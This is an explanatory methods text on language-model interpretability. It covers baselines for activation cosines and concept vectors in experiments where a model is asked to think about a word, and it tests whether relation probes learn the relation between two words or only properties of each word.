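A cosine between two words' activations is more convincing if it agrees with the model's answers about those words. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this agreement with 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, the model is given a cue word and 16 candidates and picks the two most related to the cue. Pairing each cue with every other noun once took 313 trials. In free association, the model writes five words it associates with the cue, and the researchers repeated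 this 126 times per cue.

Each cue has a row of counts showing how often the model gave each response. The behavioural similarity of two words is the cosine between their rows. "Dog" and "wolf" would count as similar because they lead to similar responses, even if the model never picks one for the other. The forced-choice instructions give both "cat" and "leash" as good answers for "dog", so the task combines shared meaning with co-occurrence.

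Schiekiera and colleagues correlated these similarities with mean-centred cosines between activations. The average correlation over models, layers and prompts was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. For comparison, it was 0.20 for FastText (a set of fixed word vectors), 0.11 for the older language model BERT, and 0.74 for the average of the other seven models.

Much of the agreement could therefore come from structure that all language models share. To see what a model's own behaviour adds, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the model's cosines from FastText, BERT and the average of the other models, then added the behavioural similarities as predictors. They trained it on pairs from 80 per cent of the words and tested it on pairs from the remaining 20 per cent. Adding the forced-choice similarities raised the share of variance explained in the test pairs,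 $R^2$, by 0.022 on average, and adding the free-association similarities raised it by 0.002.

Both gains are small next to the baseline $R^2$ of 0.569. Including both tasks raised $R^2$ to 0.587, a gain of 0.018, which is less than the gain reported for forced choice alone, so differences of a few thousandths mean little here. The gains also depend on mean-centring. Without it, forced choice added only 0.004, although the gain was positive in all eight models, and free association added nothing.

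The weak result for free association may reflect the task more than the models. Free responses come from an open vocabulary, so two cues share few responses and the cosine between their rows is noisy. Forced choice, by contrast, tests every cue against the same 5,000 words.

The forced-choice gain is evidence that behaviour and activations share some structure specific to one model, and weaker evidence that they share links between particular words. Holding out words stops the regression from memorising them, but a test word that is a hub in the activations may also be a popular answer in the task. The regression used raw counts because the usual correction for popular answers would have leaked information about the test words into training. Running the same regression on pair effects would test more directly for links between particular words.

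The match also varied with word frequency, prompt and layer. The correlation for forced choice was 0.37 among the rarest third of the nouns and 0.47 among the most common third, perhaps because the models' choices are more consistent for common words. It peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the network when the prompt asked about the word, and at 72 per cent when the researchers averaged the word's activations over 50 natural sentences. A cosine from one layer and one kind of prompt is therefore a poor guide to cosines from other layers and prompts.

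### Thinking about a word while writing a sentence

The same problems arise when a study compares an activation with a concept vector. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether models can control their activations on request. The prompt tells the model to write out a given sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, the prompt tells it not to think about aquariums.

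To build the concept vector for a word $c$, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the activation $h_c$ at the last token before its answer. He did the same for a set $B$ of 100 baseline words and subtracted their mean:

$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{w \in B} h_w$$

The subtraction removes the part of the activations that the request produces for every word. It leaves everything that sets "aquariums" apart from the average baseline word, which may include its rarity as well as its meaning. Because the model is about to answer at that point, the vector may also partly represent preparing to write about aquariums. Lindsey's evidence that the vectors represent their words is that adding them strongly enough to the activations influences the model's answers, but he warns that they may carry other meanings too.

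The signal is the cosine between this vector and the activations on the tokens of the written sentence. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 family to Opus 4.1, and found that every model had a higher average cosine when told to think about the word than when told not to. The gap typically appeared in the second half of the network. In Opus 4.1 the signal returned to baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline.

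The written sentence and the concept vector are the same under both instructions, so an unusual sentence or a concept vector that scores high with everything can't produce the gap. Both prompts also contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain the gap. Lindsey also checked whether a positive or negative phrase about the word was enough to produce it. Pairs such as "There is such thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums" produced a much smaller gap or none in Opus 4.1.

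The claim that models still represent the word when told not to think about it is less secure, because it depends on the level of the cosine similarity rather than on a difference between matched conditions. Lindsey himself suggests that some of this similarity arises simply because attention copies a little of every earlier word to later positions.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

A later replication ran the experiment on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. It used Lindsey's words and sentences but changed the baseline. Lindsey had included unrelated words in his plots of single sentences, but his comparison across layers used zero as the baseline. The replication used the cosine similarities between the same activations and vectors for unrelated concepts, such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope".

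The reason follows from the table of dot products. Write the activation as $h = \mu + x$, where $\mu$ is the mean over ordinary text and $x$ is what is particular to this token. Then

$$\cos(h, v_c) = \frac{\mu \cdot v_c + x \cdot v_c}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}$$

The first term does not depend on what the model is doing with the concept. It can be positive for "aquariums" and negative for "bread", so a cosine slightly above zero may not be evidence that the model is using the concept. Vectors for unrelated concepts also have a term like this, so their cosines show how far from zero a reading can be when nobody has mentioned the concept.

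All 14 models had a raised signal against this stricter baseline when told to think about the word. When told not to, their signal was close to the baseline, though often slightly positive. The gap between the two instructions again appeared mostly in the later layers, and its size had no clear relation to model size. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters show the effect, so the replication is better evidence for a simple attention mechanism than for an ability of models to monitor their own thoughts.

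Gemma 3 needed another correction, which the other model families did not. A few dimensions of its residual stream have far larger values than in comparable models, and they dominate the raw cosines. A small accidental value in one of these dimensions of the concept vector can outweigh everything else, as the error of 0.3 did above. The replication therefore subtracted the mean activation of the response tokens before taking cosines. Without this step, the Gemma results were very noisy.

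The replication estimated that mean from 50 prompts that asked only for the sentence and mentioned no concept. If it had used the prompts that said "think about aquariums", the mean would have contained some of the effect the experiment was meant to measure, and subtracting it would have removed that part. Centring removes only the constant part of a large dimension, so any variation from token to token remains.

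### Two scales for the same effect

Readings for unrelated concepts show a plausible range, but not the usual level for a particular concept. To measure that level, a separate study of Gemma 3 27B added a condition in which the prompt asked for the sentence without mentioning the concept. For each concept and sentence, the study could then subtract the same vector's reading in this condition. On nearly every token, the signal was higher when the model was told to think about the concept, and when it was told not to, the signal was almost indistinguishable from the no-mention condition.

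When the study plotted the same data against 99 unrelated concepts, however, the effect almost disappeared, because the band of one standard deviation on either side of their mean was much wider than the difference between the conditions. A standard deviation measures how much the concepts differ from one another, while a standard error measures how precisely their mean is estimated. With 99 concepts, the standard error is about a tenth of the standard deviation, so the same effect can lie far outside a band of one standard error and well inside a band of one standard deviation.

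Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, use another scale. Their benchmark covers 25 open-weight models, ten concepts and 50 sentences. It uses the projection onto the concept vector instead of the cosine, and most of its measures are versions of $d'$, a measure of effect size from signal detection theory. For one concept at one layer,

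$$d' = \frac{\text{mean projection with the instruction} - \text{mean projection without it}}{\text{standard deviation across sentences without it}}$$

Suppose an instruction raises a concept's reading by 0.02. If readings for that concept vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.004, $d'$ is 5, which helps show whether the instruction changes the reading. If readings for different concepts vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same rise is only 0.4 standard deviations, which helps show whether someone could recognise the concept from one reading without knowing its usual level. Gemma 3 27B has a $d'$ of about 6 for the instruction to think about a word, but the effect could still be tiny compared with the spread of unrelated concepts.

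The benchmark has six measures. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B and for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest overall score:

| Measure | What it compares | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | "Think about" with no instruction | 6.08 | 13.96 |
| Suppress | "Do not think about" with no instruction (positive if the reading falls) | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Dial Rank | Requested intensity, from 1 to 4, with the projection (rank correlation) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
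| Temporal Control | The requested third of the sentence with the rest, minus the same contrast for plain "think about" | 3.44 | 4.82 |
| Coverage | As Engage, for the part of speech with the weakest effect | 1.78 | 3.42 |
| Layer Targeting | The reading at a layer when the prompt names that layer and when it names others | 0.034 | 0.027 |

Engage is the easiest to misread. Its comparison condition doesn't mention the concept, so a high score may partly reflect the word's presence in the prompt. It also uses the layer with the largest effect, which Kowalski and colleagues point out makes the score positive even when there is no effect. Dial Rank is better controlled because its four prompts contain the same word and request and differ only in the number. Layer Targeting was close to zero in every model.

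The rule for discarding bad copies could also raise Engage. Kowalski and colleagues keep any copy with a similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. "The bus was crowded, but I found a seat near the back" with "bread" inserted would score about 0.95, so it would be kept. In the separate study of Gemma 3 27B, the model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 trials with the instruction to think about a word, usually because it worked the word into the sentence. That study excluded those trials. Some of the signal in Kowalski and colleagues' results may therefore come from trials in which the model wrote the word, though it is not clear how many.

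### Is the rise specific to the concept?

An instruction to think about bread might raise the readings of all concept vectors, for example by lengthening the activations. Kowalski and colleagues corrected for this in a second experiment, in which Gemma 3 27B solved polynomial problems while thinking about one of 30 concepts. They took the rise in the requested concept's reading and subtracted the average rise for the other 29. This combines the two baselines, the concept's own usual level and the readings for unrelated concepts.

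The corrected rise was positive but shrank somewhat as the problems got harder, while the readings of the other 29 concepts rose. For the hardest problems, the confidence interval for the corrected rise included zero. Tracking only the requested concept would not have shown that its signal was becoming less specific.

The projection also depends on the length of the activations. In the writing task, the projection rose under "think about" mostly because the cosine rose, meaning that the activations turned towards the concept vector. Under "do not think about", the cosine in later layers stayed above its level without an instruction, but the activations became shorter, which brought the projection back near its baseline. Judging by the projection alone, the model would seem to have nearly returned to normal, even though the cosine still shows a trace of the concept. Transformers usually rescale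 the residual stream before each layer uses it, so this trace may affect later layers more than the projection suggests.

Where the signal appears may also help explain what it is. Kowalski and colleagues found that it was strongest on punctuation and determiners such as "the", and suggest that these tokens have spare capacity because copying them takes little information. In the separate study of Gemma 3 27B, the signal peaked where the concept could be the next word. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the", but not "They watched the sunset". On this explanation, part of the signal represents the word as a possible continuation. Both explanations fit the signal on determiners, but the second fits the signal on punctuation less well.

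A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a shorter account of the benchmark, objected that the reading for "bread" may combine the meaning of bread with its relevance to the current instruction. A model told to avoid bread may represent that instruction in a different direction, which the concept vector for bread would not detect. The authors replied that a representation of the instruction was in keeping with what they wanted to measure. Including it is reasonable for a benchmark of control, but a low reading would then be poor evidence that the model has stopped representing the concept.

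### Does the concept vector recognise the concept?

All of these comparisons assume that the concept vector represents its concept. One way to test this is to compare the vector with text that describes the concept without naming it. A vector for "bread" should have a higher cosine similarity with a description of kneading dough and waiting for it to rise than with a description of a bus journey.

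The study of Gemma 3 27B tested two kinds of vector this way. The first, made with Lindsey's recipe, came from the activation at the last token before the answer to "Tell me about bread". The second came from the activations at the word itself in four short sentences. Both had the average for the baseline words subtracted. The first kind was poor at separating text about the concept from unrelated text. The second had higher cosines with text about the concept and generally gave stronger results in the writing experiment.

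Both kinds of vector showed the effect in the same direction, so the finding that the instruction changes the activations does not depend on how the vectors are built. But a vector that fails to detect descriptions of bread is weak evidence that the model is thinking about bread. This failure occurred in one model, and the method may work better in Claude, where the vectors did influence answers as expected.

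Part of the problem may be that a single cosine is a crude measure. The study also tested eight of the concepts with a natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in words. Another language model then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average was 54.4 under "think about", 1.2 under "don't think about" and 0.04 with no mention. These scores separate the conditions far more clearly than cosines do, but they depend on two more models.

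### What the corrections remove

A correction is sound only if what it removes is irrelevant to the claim. Removing the directions in which vectors vary most is riskiest, because those directions may contain more than noise. Acharya and colleagues studied these directions in the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. They ordered directions by how much the matrix's token vectors vary along them, and located 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, in 17 models.

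Concept vectors computed from activations lay mostly in directions with little variance. On average, the highest-variance directions had to cover 93 per cent of the variance to capture half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 76 per cent for a random vector. Subtracting paired activations could produce this pattern by cancelling what the pairs share, but Acharya and colleagues also found it in features learned without subtraction and in trained linear probes, in the models where they tested them. Removing high-variance directions should therefore spare much of a concept vector.

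It would still lose some useful information. In six of eight models, a probe for parts of speech did better on the tenth of directions with the most variance than on the tenth with the least. In the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, it did worse. Differences between token vectors also lay mainly in high-variance directions, so a concept vector built from the unembedding matrix would lose much more than one built from activations. These results are for variance in the unembedding matrix, whose high-variance directions may differ from the outlier dimensions of the activations.

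The other corrections carry similar risks:

| Correction | What it removes | What it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine instead of projection | Differences in the length of activations | A real change in strength that shows up as length |
| Mean-centring | The part that all items in the set share | A shared meaning: in a set of animals, what makes them animals |
| Rescaling dimensions or removing high-variance directions | The dominance of a few large dimensions | Grammar and other content in those dimensions |
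| Comparing only words of similar frequency | Similarity due to both words being rare or common | Real links between common and rare words, such as "camel" and "dromedary" |
| Subtracting readings for unrelated concepts | A rise shared by all concepts | Part of the effect if the controls are related, as "ice" is to "snow" in Lindsey's lists |
| Subtracting a reading with no mention of the concept | The usual level for that sentence and concept vector | A link already in the sentence, as when "bread" meets "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" |

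## Test whether a pair probe has learned the relation or the items

Cosines and projections use a fixed formula, but a trained pair probe learns whatever separates the linked pairs from the unlinked ones in its training data, which may be a property of just one of the words. Researchers found this in the 2010s when they trained probes to detect hypernymy, the relation between a word and its category, as in "salmon" and "animal". The probes scored almost perfectly, but they also classified "rifle" as a kind of "animal".

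### What a linear probe can compute from two word vectors

These early probes took a fixed vector $x$ for the first word and $y$ for the second, joined them end to end, and fed the result to a linear classifier. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, set out why this cannot work, following an argument by Levy and colleagues (2015). The classifier has one weight for each entry of the joined vector, so its weights split into a half for each word:

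$$s(x,y) = w_1 \cdot x + w_2 \cdot y$$

The first term depends only on the first word and the second term only on the second word, so the score is a sum of two item effects and its pair effect is exactly zero. A probe on the difference $y - x$ has the same problem, because $w \cdot (y-x) = w \cdot y - w \cdot x$.

For any two pairs and their swapped versions, it follows that

$$s(\text{rifle, weapon}) + s(\text{salmon, animal}) = s(\text{rifle, animal}) + s(\text{salmon, weapon})$$

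since both sides contain the same four terms. If the two true pairs score above the threshold for "hypernym", the two false pairs cannot both score below it. More training data does not help, and neither does converting the scores to probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged.

One way to give the probe a pair effect is to add products. Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, multiplied the two vectors entry by entry and gave the classifier the products as extra inputs:

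$$s(x,y) = w_1 \cdot x + w_2 \cdot y + \sum_k c_k\, x_k y_k$$

If every $c_k$ is 1, the last term is the dot product of the two vectors. A nonlinear classifier can form similar combinations by itself.

Probes on language models usually get their pair effect instead from a single activation that the model computed after processing both words. By then the model's nonlinear layers have combined the words, so the activation can contain an interaction $\gamma(x,y)$, and a linear probe with weights $w$ has the pair effect $w \cdot \gamma(x,y)$. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is only possible from the second word onwards, because the activation at the first word contains nothing about the second.

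Such a probe can have a pair effect, but training may not produce one. The activation also contains the separate contributions of the two words, which were much larger than the interaction in the models Houghton and colleagues studied. If the words alone predict the labels, the probe will probably use their separate contributions.

### Lexical memorisation

Baroni and colleagues introduced the probe on joined vectors in 2012, and it was very successful at first. Levy and colleagues then tested it on five data sets and concluded, as Roller and Erk report, that it had learned only whether the second word was a typical hypernym, an effect known as lexical memorisation. If the training data pairs "dog", "cat" and "cow" with "animal", and every such pair is positive, the probe can give a high score to any pair that ends in "animal", including "sofa" and "animal".

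Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, in which no word from the training pairs occurs in the test pairs. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan's *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) made the split stricter by also giving the validation pairs their own vocabulary, because choosing the probe's settings on words seen in training would favour memorisation. On the paper's data, the joined-vector probe's $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75 with a random split and 0.64 with a lexical split.

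Memorisation may not account for the whole drop. A lexical split discards every pair whose words fall into different parts, which reduced the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335. A second method, which classified pairs by the phrases that connect the two words in text, also scored lower, falling from 0.76 to 0.66. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute that fall to overly general patterns rather than memorisation.

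They also argue that the lexical split is stricter than most applications require. A system in use usually has to classify new pairs of familiar words, and the fact that "animal" is often a category helps it do so. That argument is reasonable for a classifier that only has to be useful, but it does not support the claim that the vectors encode the relation.

HyperLex, a set of 2,616 word pairs, shows how memorisation affects individual scores. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much the first word in each pair is a type of the second. They then trained two linear regressions, ordinary least squares and ridge regression (which penalises large weights), to predict the ratings from the joined word vectors.

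| Pair | People | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal, animal | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
| plant, animal | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| rib, animal | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| animal, mammal | 1.25 | 6.61 | 4.99 |
| fungus, plant | 4.75 | 7.94 | 7.51 |
| foot, plant | 0.42 | 7.86 | 6.05 |

People's ratings of "mammal" and "plant" as types of animal differ by almost ten points, but the least-squares predictions differ by 0.19. The regression adds one term for each word, so the 0.19-point gap comes entirely from the first word and would be the same if the second word were "vehicle" instead of "animal".

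Scores like these still look fairly good on a random split, because many of the test pairs that end in "animal" should be rated highly. On the lexical split, almost all the least-squares models and many of the ridge models did no better than the cosine of the two vectors, which needs no training.

### Why new words are not enough

A probe can also pass a lexical split without learning the relation. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) repeated the test with larger training sets and found that performance on new words did not fall dramatically. They suggest that the probes had learned which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms. If "device" is in the training data and "appliance" is in the test data, the probe can classify "appliance" as a hypernym because its vector is close to that of "device".

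Roller and Erk's analysis of the weights supports the same conclusion. They looked for the contexts that best matched the half of the weights applied to the category word, and found many phrases of the form "animals such as cats". The probe had in effect learned to detect words that often come before "such as". That is a real property of category words, and it carries over to words the probe has never seen. But it doesn't depend on the other word in the pair, so it can't show that "animal" is the category for "salmon" and not for "rifle".

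To test whether probes had learned the relation or only the items, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg added 139 swapped pairs to their test set, including "rifle" with "animal" and "salmon" with "weapon". The second word in each pair was the correct category of some other word. The best probe, a logistic regression on joined vectors, classified 121 of the 139 pairs as hypernym pairs. Its average precision over the 100 highest-ranked pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an untrained measure, which combines the cosine with the overlap between the two words' contexts, rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

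Some of the 121 may be correct answers, since the second words included very general ones such as "object" and a true hypernym pair can be missing from the data set. But the probe was linear, so the equation for the four pairs applies to it, and it was bound to make many errors.

An easier check is to train a second probe on one word alone. Vu and Shwartz did this for several relations at once. The table gives $F_1$ in per cent for the best linear classifier of each kind. BLESS covers relations such as category, part, attribute and typical event, along with random pairs. ROOT09 includes swapped hypernym pairs among its negatives.

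| Data set and split | Second word only | Both words | Both words, with products or squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS, random | 84.4 | 83.8 | 89.5 |
| BLESS, new words | 69.9 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| BLESS, new topic | 70.9 | 69.9 | 77.0 |
| ROOT09, random | 68.5 | 65.9 | 84.6 |
| ROOT09, new words | 66.7 | 66.0 | 77.9 |

On BLESS, the first word adds almost nothing under any of the three splits. The relation is often predictable from the second word's part of speech, since a verb suggests an event and an adjective suggests an attribute. New words and new topics make the task harder, but a probe can still use this shortcut.

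The swapped pairs in ROOT09 make the second word less informative, and a probe gains a lot there if it can represent the pair. Adding products raised the score by 12 to 19 points. On the random split, a nonlinear classifier scored 87.3 with both words and 66.1 with the second word alone.

Part of this gain may have little to do with particular relations. In BLESS, the average cosine between the two words was 0.14 for random pairs and between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five relations. Vu and Shwartz infer that the products mainly help to distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. A probe can therefore reject "salmon" and "weapon" because the words are unrelated, without having learned anything about categories. Testing for hypernymy also requires negative pairs with a different relation, such as "salmon" and "fin".

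### Building a swapped test

The simplest method is to make the unlinked pairs by shuffling the second words of the linked ones. LEDS, another hypernymy data set, does this with 1,385 pairs from WordNet. Every word then occurs equally often in linked and unlinked pairs, so a probe that reads only one word can do no better than chance on the full set. Roller and Erk noticed that "such as" phrases were much less prominent in the weights of a probe trained on LEDS, and attributed this to the shuffling.

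To test on new words too, the researcher has to split the vocabulary first and then shuffle within each part. Someone should also read through the shuffled pairs, because a few will be related by accident, as when "salmon" may end up with "food".

A probe's result also depends on whether it saw unrelated pairs during training. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) tested this on vector differences with a split vocabulary. The standard classifier's precision dropped quickly as random pairs were added to the test set, up to five times the number of original pairs. With the most random pairs, a classifier trained with negative samples had the higher $F$ score. A classifier that has seen only related pairs was never trained to tell them from unrelated ones, so a poor result on swapped pairs may reflect the training data as much as the vectors.

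### Relatedness ratings and the "would eat" test

The same choice of test arises with current language models. One series of experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, used both a weak and a strong test. In the weak test, the model read short texts such as "An apple and orchard", in both orders, and a ridge regression predicted from the activations how related people had judged the two objects to be. The prediction was best around layer 10.

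The write-up reports no split by item for this experiment. If the same objects occurred in training and test pairs, the regression could have learned that people give high ratings to almost any pair containing certain objects. Another problem is that one order of a pair may have been in the training data and the reverse order in the test data.

An additive baseline would show how much this matters. It predicts each test rating from the overall mean and the two objects' average ratings in the training pairs, without using the model. The regression on activations is evidence of a link only to the extent that it beats this baseline, ideally on objects that were not in the training pairs.

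The depth of the peak does not show whether the probe has learned the relation or the items. Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to predict in layers 2 to 7, and the pair probe peaked later. A relation could explain the later peak, but so could a sum of two item effects, because the sum also requires information about both objects in the same activation, and attention takes some layers to copy information about the first object to the position of the second.

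A second experiment in the series has a much better design. Its texts name a food and an animal, as in "A carrot and rabbit", and the probe predicts whether the animal would eat the food:

| | Herbivore | Carnivore |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | yes | no |
| Meat | no | yes |

The experimenter trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, then did the reverse. A probe that reads only the food learns from the herbivores that plants mean "yes" and meat means "no". Both rules are wrong for carnivores, so its accuracy is zero, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent in a balanced set. A probe that reads only the animal does no better than guessing, because half the pairs for each animal are positive.

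A probe that only adds the two item effects together still fails. Replacing a rabbit with a lion raises or lowers the scores of all foods by the same amount, so plants still score above meat. If both scores now fall on the same side of the threshold, the probe is right about one of the two foods. Otherwise it is right about neither, so its accuracy for the lion is 50 per cent at best. Accuracy above chance therefore requires a pair effect. The write-up reports above-chance accuracy, which is highest in layers 8 to 12.

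### Unexpectedness as a rival explanation

A pair effect can still come from something other than whether the animal eats the food. "Rabbit" is a more likely word after "A carrot and" than after "A steak and", and the reverse is true for "lion". Unexpected words leave traces in the activations, as Li and colleagues found for three earlier models. If the trace is similar for all animals, a probe trained on herbivores can learn that an unexpected word means "no" and apply that rule to carnivores. It would do well in the test without any information about diets.

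Unlike the earlier explanations, unexpectedness depends on both words, so neither a split by item nor a swapped design removes this confound. Swapping often makes it worse, since shuffled pairs are usually less expected than real ones.

Pairs in which expectation doesn't match diet would be more informative. "Mutton" and "sheep" often occur together, as do "venison" and "deer", but sheep do not eat mutton and deer do not eat venison. A probe that reads expectedness or general association will tend to output "yes" for these pairs, while a probe that reads diet should output "no". The opposite case is an animal and a food it would eat but is rarely mentioned with, such as an iguana and a courgette.

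The researcher can also measure expectedness directly by recording the log-probability that the model gives to the animal's name after the food. A probe that has learned the relation should separate edible from inedible foods even among pairs with similar log-probabilities. It is better to compare log-probabilities for the same animal after different foods, because "rabbit" is a more common word than "iguana".

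As with "coffee" and "cup", expectedness is a rival explanation only if the claim is about more than co-occurrence.

### Swapped words in analogies

The same series tested four-word analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". There were fifty of them, each in four equivalent orders. The experimenter made two kinds of invalid version:

| Version | Text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
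| Valid | Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken | Nothing |
| Easy | Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree | Neither pair belongs together |
| Hard | Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg | The second pair runs the wrong way |

All versions contain the same four words. Across the four orders, each word occurs once in every position, both in the valid versions and in each kind of invalid version. A sum of item effects therefore contains no information about validity, even if a word's effect depends on its position.

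Memorised pairs could still help with the easy contrast. If one order of an analogy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the probe may recognise "a seed and a tree" from training. Keeping all versions of an analogy in the same fold would prevent this, but the write-up does not mention doing so.

The hard contrast excludes that shortcut. Over the four orders, "a seed and a tree" comes first once and second once among the valid versions, and likewise among the hard invalid ones, so the probe has to use the relation between the two pairs. In both contrasts, accuracy peaked at around layer 12, slightly deeper than for the relation between two words.

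Expectedness remains a possible explanation here too. After "Like a seed and a tree", the model may predict another young thing followed by its adult form, which would make "a chicken" slightly unexpected. The probe may then be partly detecting the broken pattern. That is close to the intended claim for this contrast, because the second pair breaks the pattern only if the model has picked up the direction of the first. In the easy contrast, a poor fit between two neighbouring words is enough to make the text unexpected.

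### A probe for four relations

Diera and Scherp tested their probe for synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms on words that were not in its training set, so it could not have memorised them. It may still have learned what typical members of each class look like. Many English antonyms have a negative prefix, for example, so "unhappy" is a good clue to antonymy whatever the other word is. This could be one reason antonyms were the easiest class. Pairing words like "unhappy" with unrelated words like "legal" would show whether the probe's answer depends on both words.

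Diera and Scherp ran a different test, which reversed the order of the words. If "The word animal relates to dog" belongs to one of the two category relations, "The word dog relates to animal" belongs to the other, so the correct label changes. Random pairs keep their label. These are the accuracies in per cent at the best layer:

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms, original order | 69 | 71 | 88 |
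| Hypernyms, reversed | 60 | 63 | 81 |
| Hyponyms, original order | 67 | 74 | 89 |
| Hyponyms, reversed | 43 | 45 | 65 |
| Random, original order | 67 | 75 | 91 |
| Random, reversed | 64 | 71 | 91 |

Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent the direction of the hierarchy unevenly and favour hypernymy. Another possible explanation is that the words in the two classes differ in other ways, because the data set's hypernym and hyponym pairs were drawn separately and without overlap. A probe that partly relies on such differences will give the same answer when the two words are swapped.

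Good performance on reversed pairs would not have been enough to show that the probe detects the relation either. Let $g$ measure how general a word is. A probe with the score $g(y) - g(x)$ changes sign whenever the words swap places, so it passes the reversal test perfectly, although it is only a sum of two item effects. It would also classify "rifle" and "animal" as a category pair. The high accuracy on random pairs makes such a simple probe unlikely in Llama, unless the words in the random pairs are recognisable on their own. Making the random pairs by shuffling the words of the related pairs would rule that out.

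Diera and Scherp also looked for the parts of the activation that the probe relies on. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned set of 32,768. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest weights in a probe (256 in Llama). Adding these features to the activations of random pairs increased the share that the probe assigned to the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Adding the same number of randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of that effect.

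These interventions identify which features change the probe's output, and Diera and Scherp do not claim that the features influence the model's own predictions. The interventions also do not show whether the probe has learned the relation or the items. If the probe recognises antonyms by words such as "unhappy", features that respond to such words will have large weights, and adding those features will make the probe classify random pairs as antonyms.

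### Do linear relation decoders capture relations?

Another line of work starts from one item and predicts the other. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that a simple linear map often reproduces how a model gets from a subject to the answer for a given relation, as from "France" to "Paris" for capital cities. If $h$ is the activation at the subject's last token, the decoder computes $Wh + b$, and the model's output layer turns the result into a score for each possible answer. If $u_o$ is the output vector for answer $o$, then, leaving out normalisation,

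$$s(h,o) = u_o \cdot b + u_o^{\top} W h$$

The first term is the same for every subject and favours answers that are common for the relation. The second multiplies the subject by the answer, so it can contain a pair effect. Subtracting row and column means leaves

$$r(h,o) = (u_o - \bar{u})^{\top}\, W\, (h - \bar{h})$$

A relation decoder can therefore do what a linear probe on joined vectors cannot. It is still unclear whether $W$ represents the relation it was fitted to.

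Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. With 47 relations, this gives a 47-by-47 table of accuracies. If each decoder captured only its own relation, the accuracies off the diagonal would be close to zero. Most decoders worked best on their own relation, but several also scored above 0.7 on another.

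Decoders overlap when their relations have the same type of answer. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic each partly work on the other two relations. The decoder for a word's first letter is good at producing superlatives, probably because "larger" and "largest" begin like "large". Christ and colleagues added relations that deliberately overlap, for a total of 79, and concluded that the decoders extract coarse properties. On this view, the decoder for a capital city's country and the decoder for a dish's country both extract a country.

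This would also explain why the decoders are so easy to compress. Christ and colleagues replaced the original 47 matrices, which have about 788 million parameters in total, with a shared structure of fewer than one million that predicted answers more accurately. But on new subjects from the larger set of relations, the compressed decoders were right only 42 per cent of the time on average. Always guessing a relation's most common answer was right 30 per cent of the time, so much of the decoders' accuracy could come from the term that ignores the subject.

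Other evidence suggests that the subject's activation often contains the answer before the model has read any relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that attributes of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages are linearly decodable from the subject's activation in five language models, more strongly in the middle and later layers than in the input embeddings.

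In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that does not state the relation to predict how well its decoder will work. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for", estimated how the subject's activation influences the next word, and recorded how highly this estimate ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with the decoder's faithfulness, which is how often it reproduces the model's own answer. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5 per cent for a person's father to 87.5 per cent for a country's capital.

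The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues left out one type of subject at a time, and it did not weaken when they controlled for how common the answers are and how many subjects share each one. They conclude that decodability is largely a property of the subject's representation. The estimate is rough because there are only 28 relations, and they chose the decoders' settings on the same subjects they scored.

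The exceptions show how a decoder can succeed when the subject carries little information about the answer. Decoding the gender of a first name did 29 percentage points better than the neutral readout predicted, because there are only two possible answers. Decoding a person's university did 26 points better than predicted. For 54 of the 91 people, the first token of the model's answer was "University", so a decoder could agree with the model without identifying which university.

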